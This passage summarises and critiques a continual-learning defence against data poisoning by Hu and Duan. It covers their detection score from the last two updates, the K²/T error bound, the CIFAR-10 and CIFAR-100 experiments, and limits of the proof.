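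If the attacker poisons only K of T tasks, Hu and Duan can guarantee an excess error of order K²/T in linear regression with poisoned labels. Their defence computes a score from the last two updates that cancels the influence of all earlier ones, and discards both updates if the score is unusually high. In experiments on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 image sets, they poisoned 10 of 100 tasks, and the score detected every attack. K²/T equals 1 in this setting, so the theoretical guarantee is weak and the experiments are better evidence for the defence.

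A method that stores old examples did better than a standard regularization-based method against these occasional shifts, but worse when the attacker added limited noise to tasks throughout training. The proof for the detection score assumes that one true rule underlies all the tasks, so it doesn't show that the score can distinguish an attack from a sudden genuine change, which the defence might also discard.
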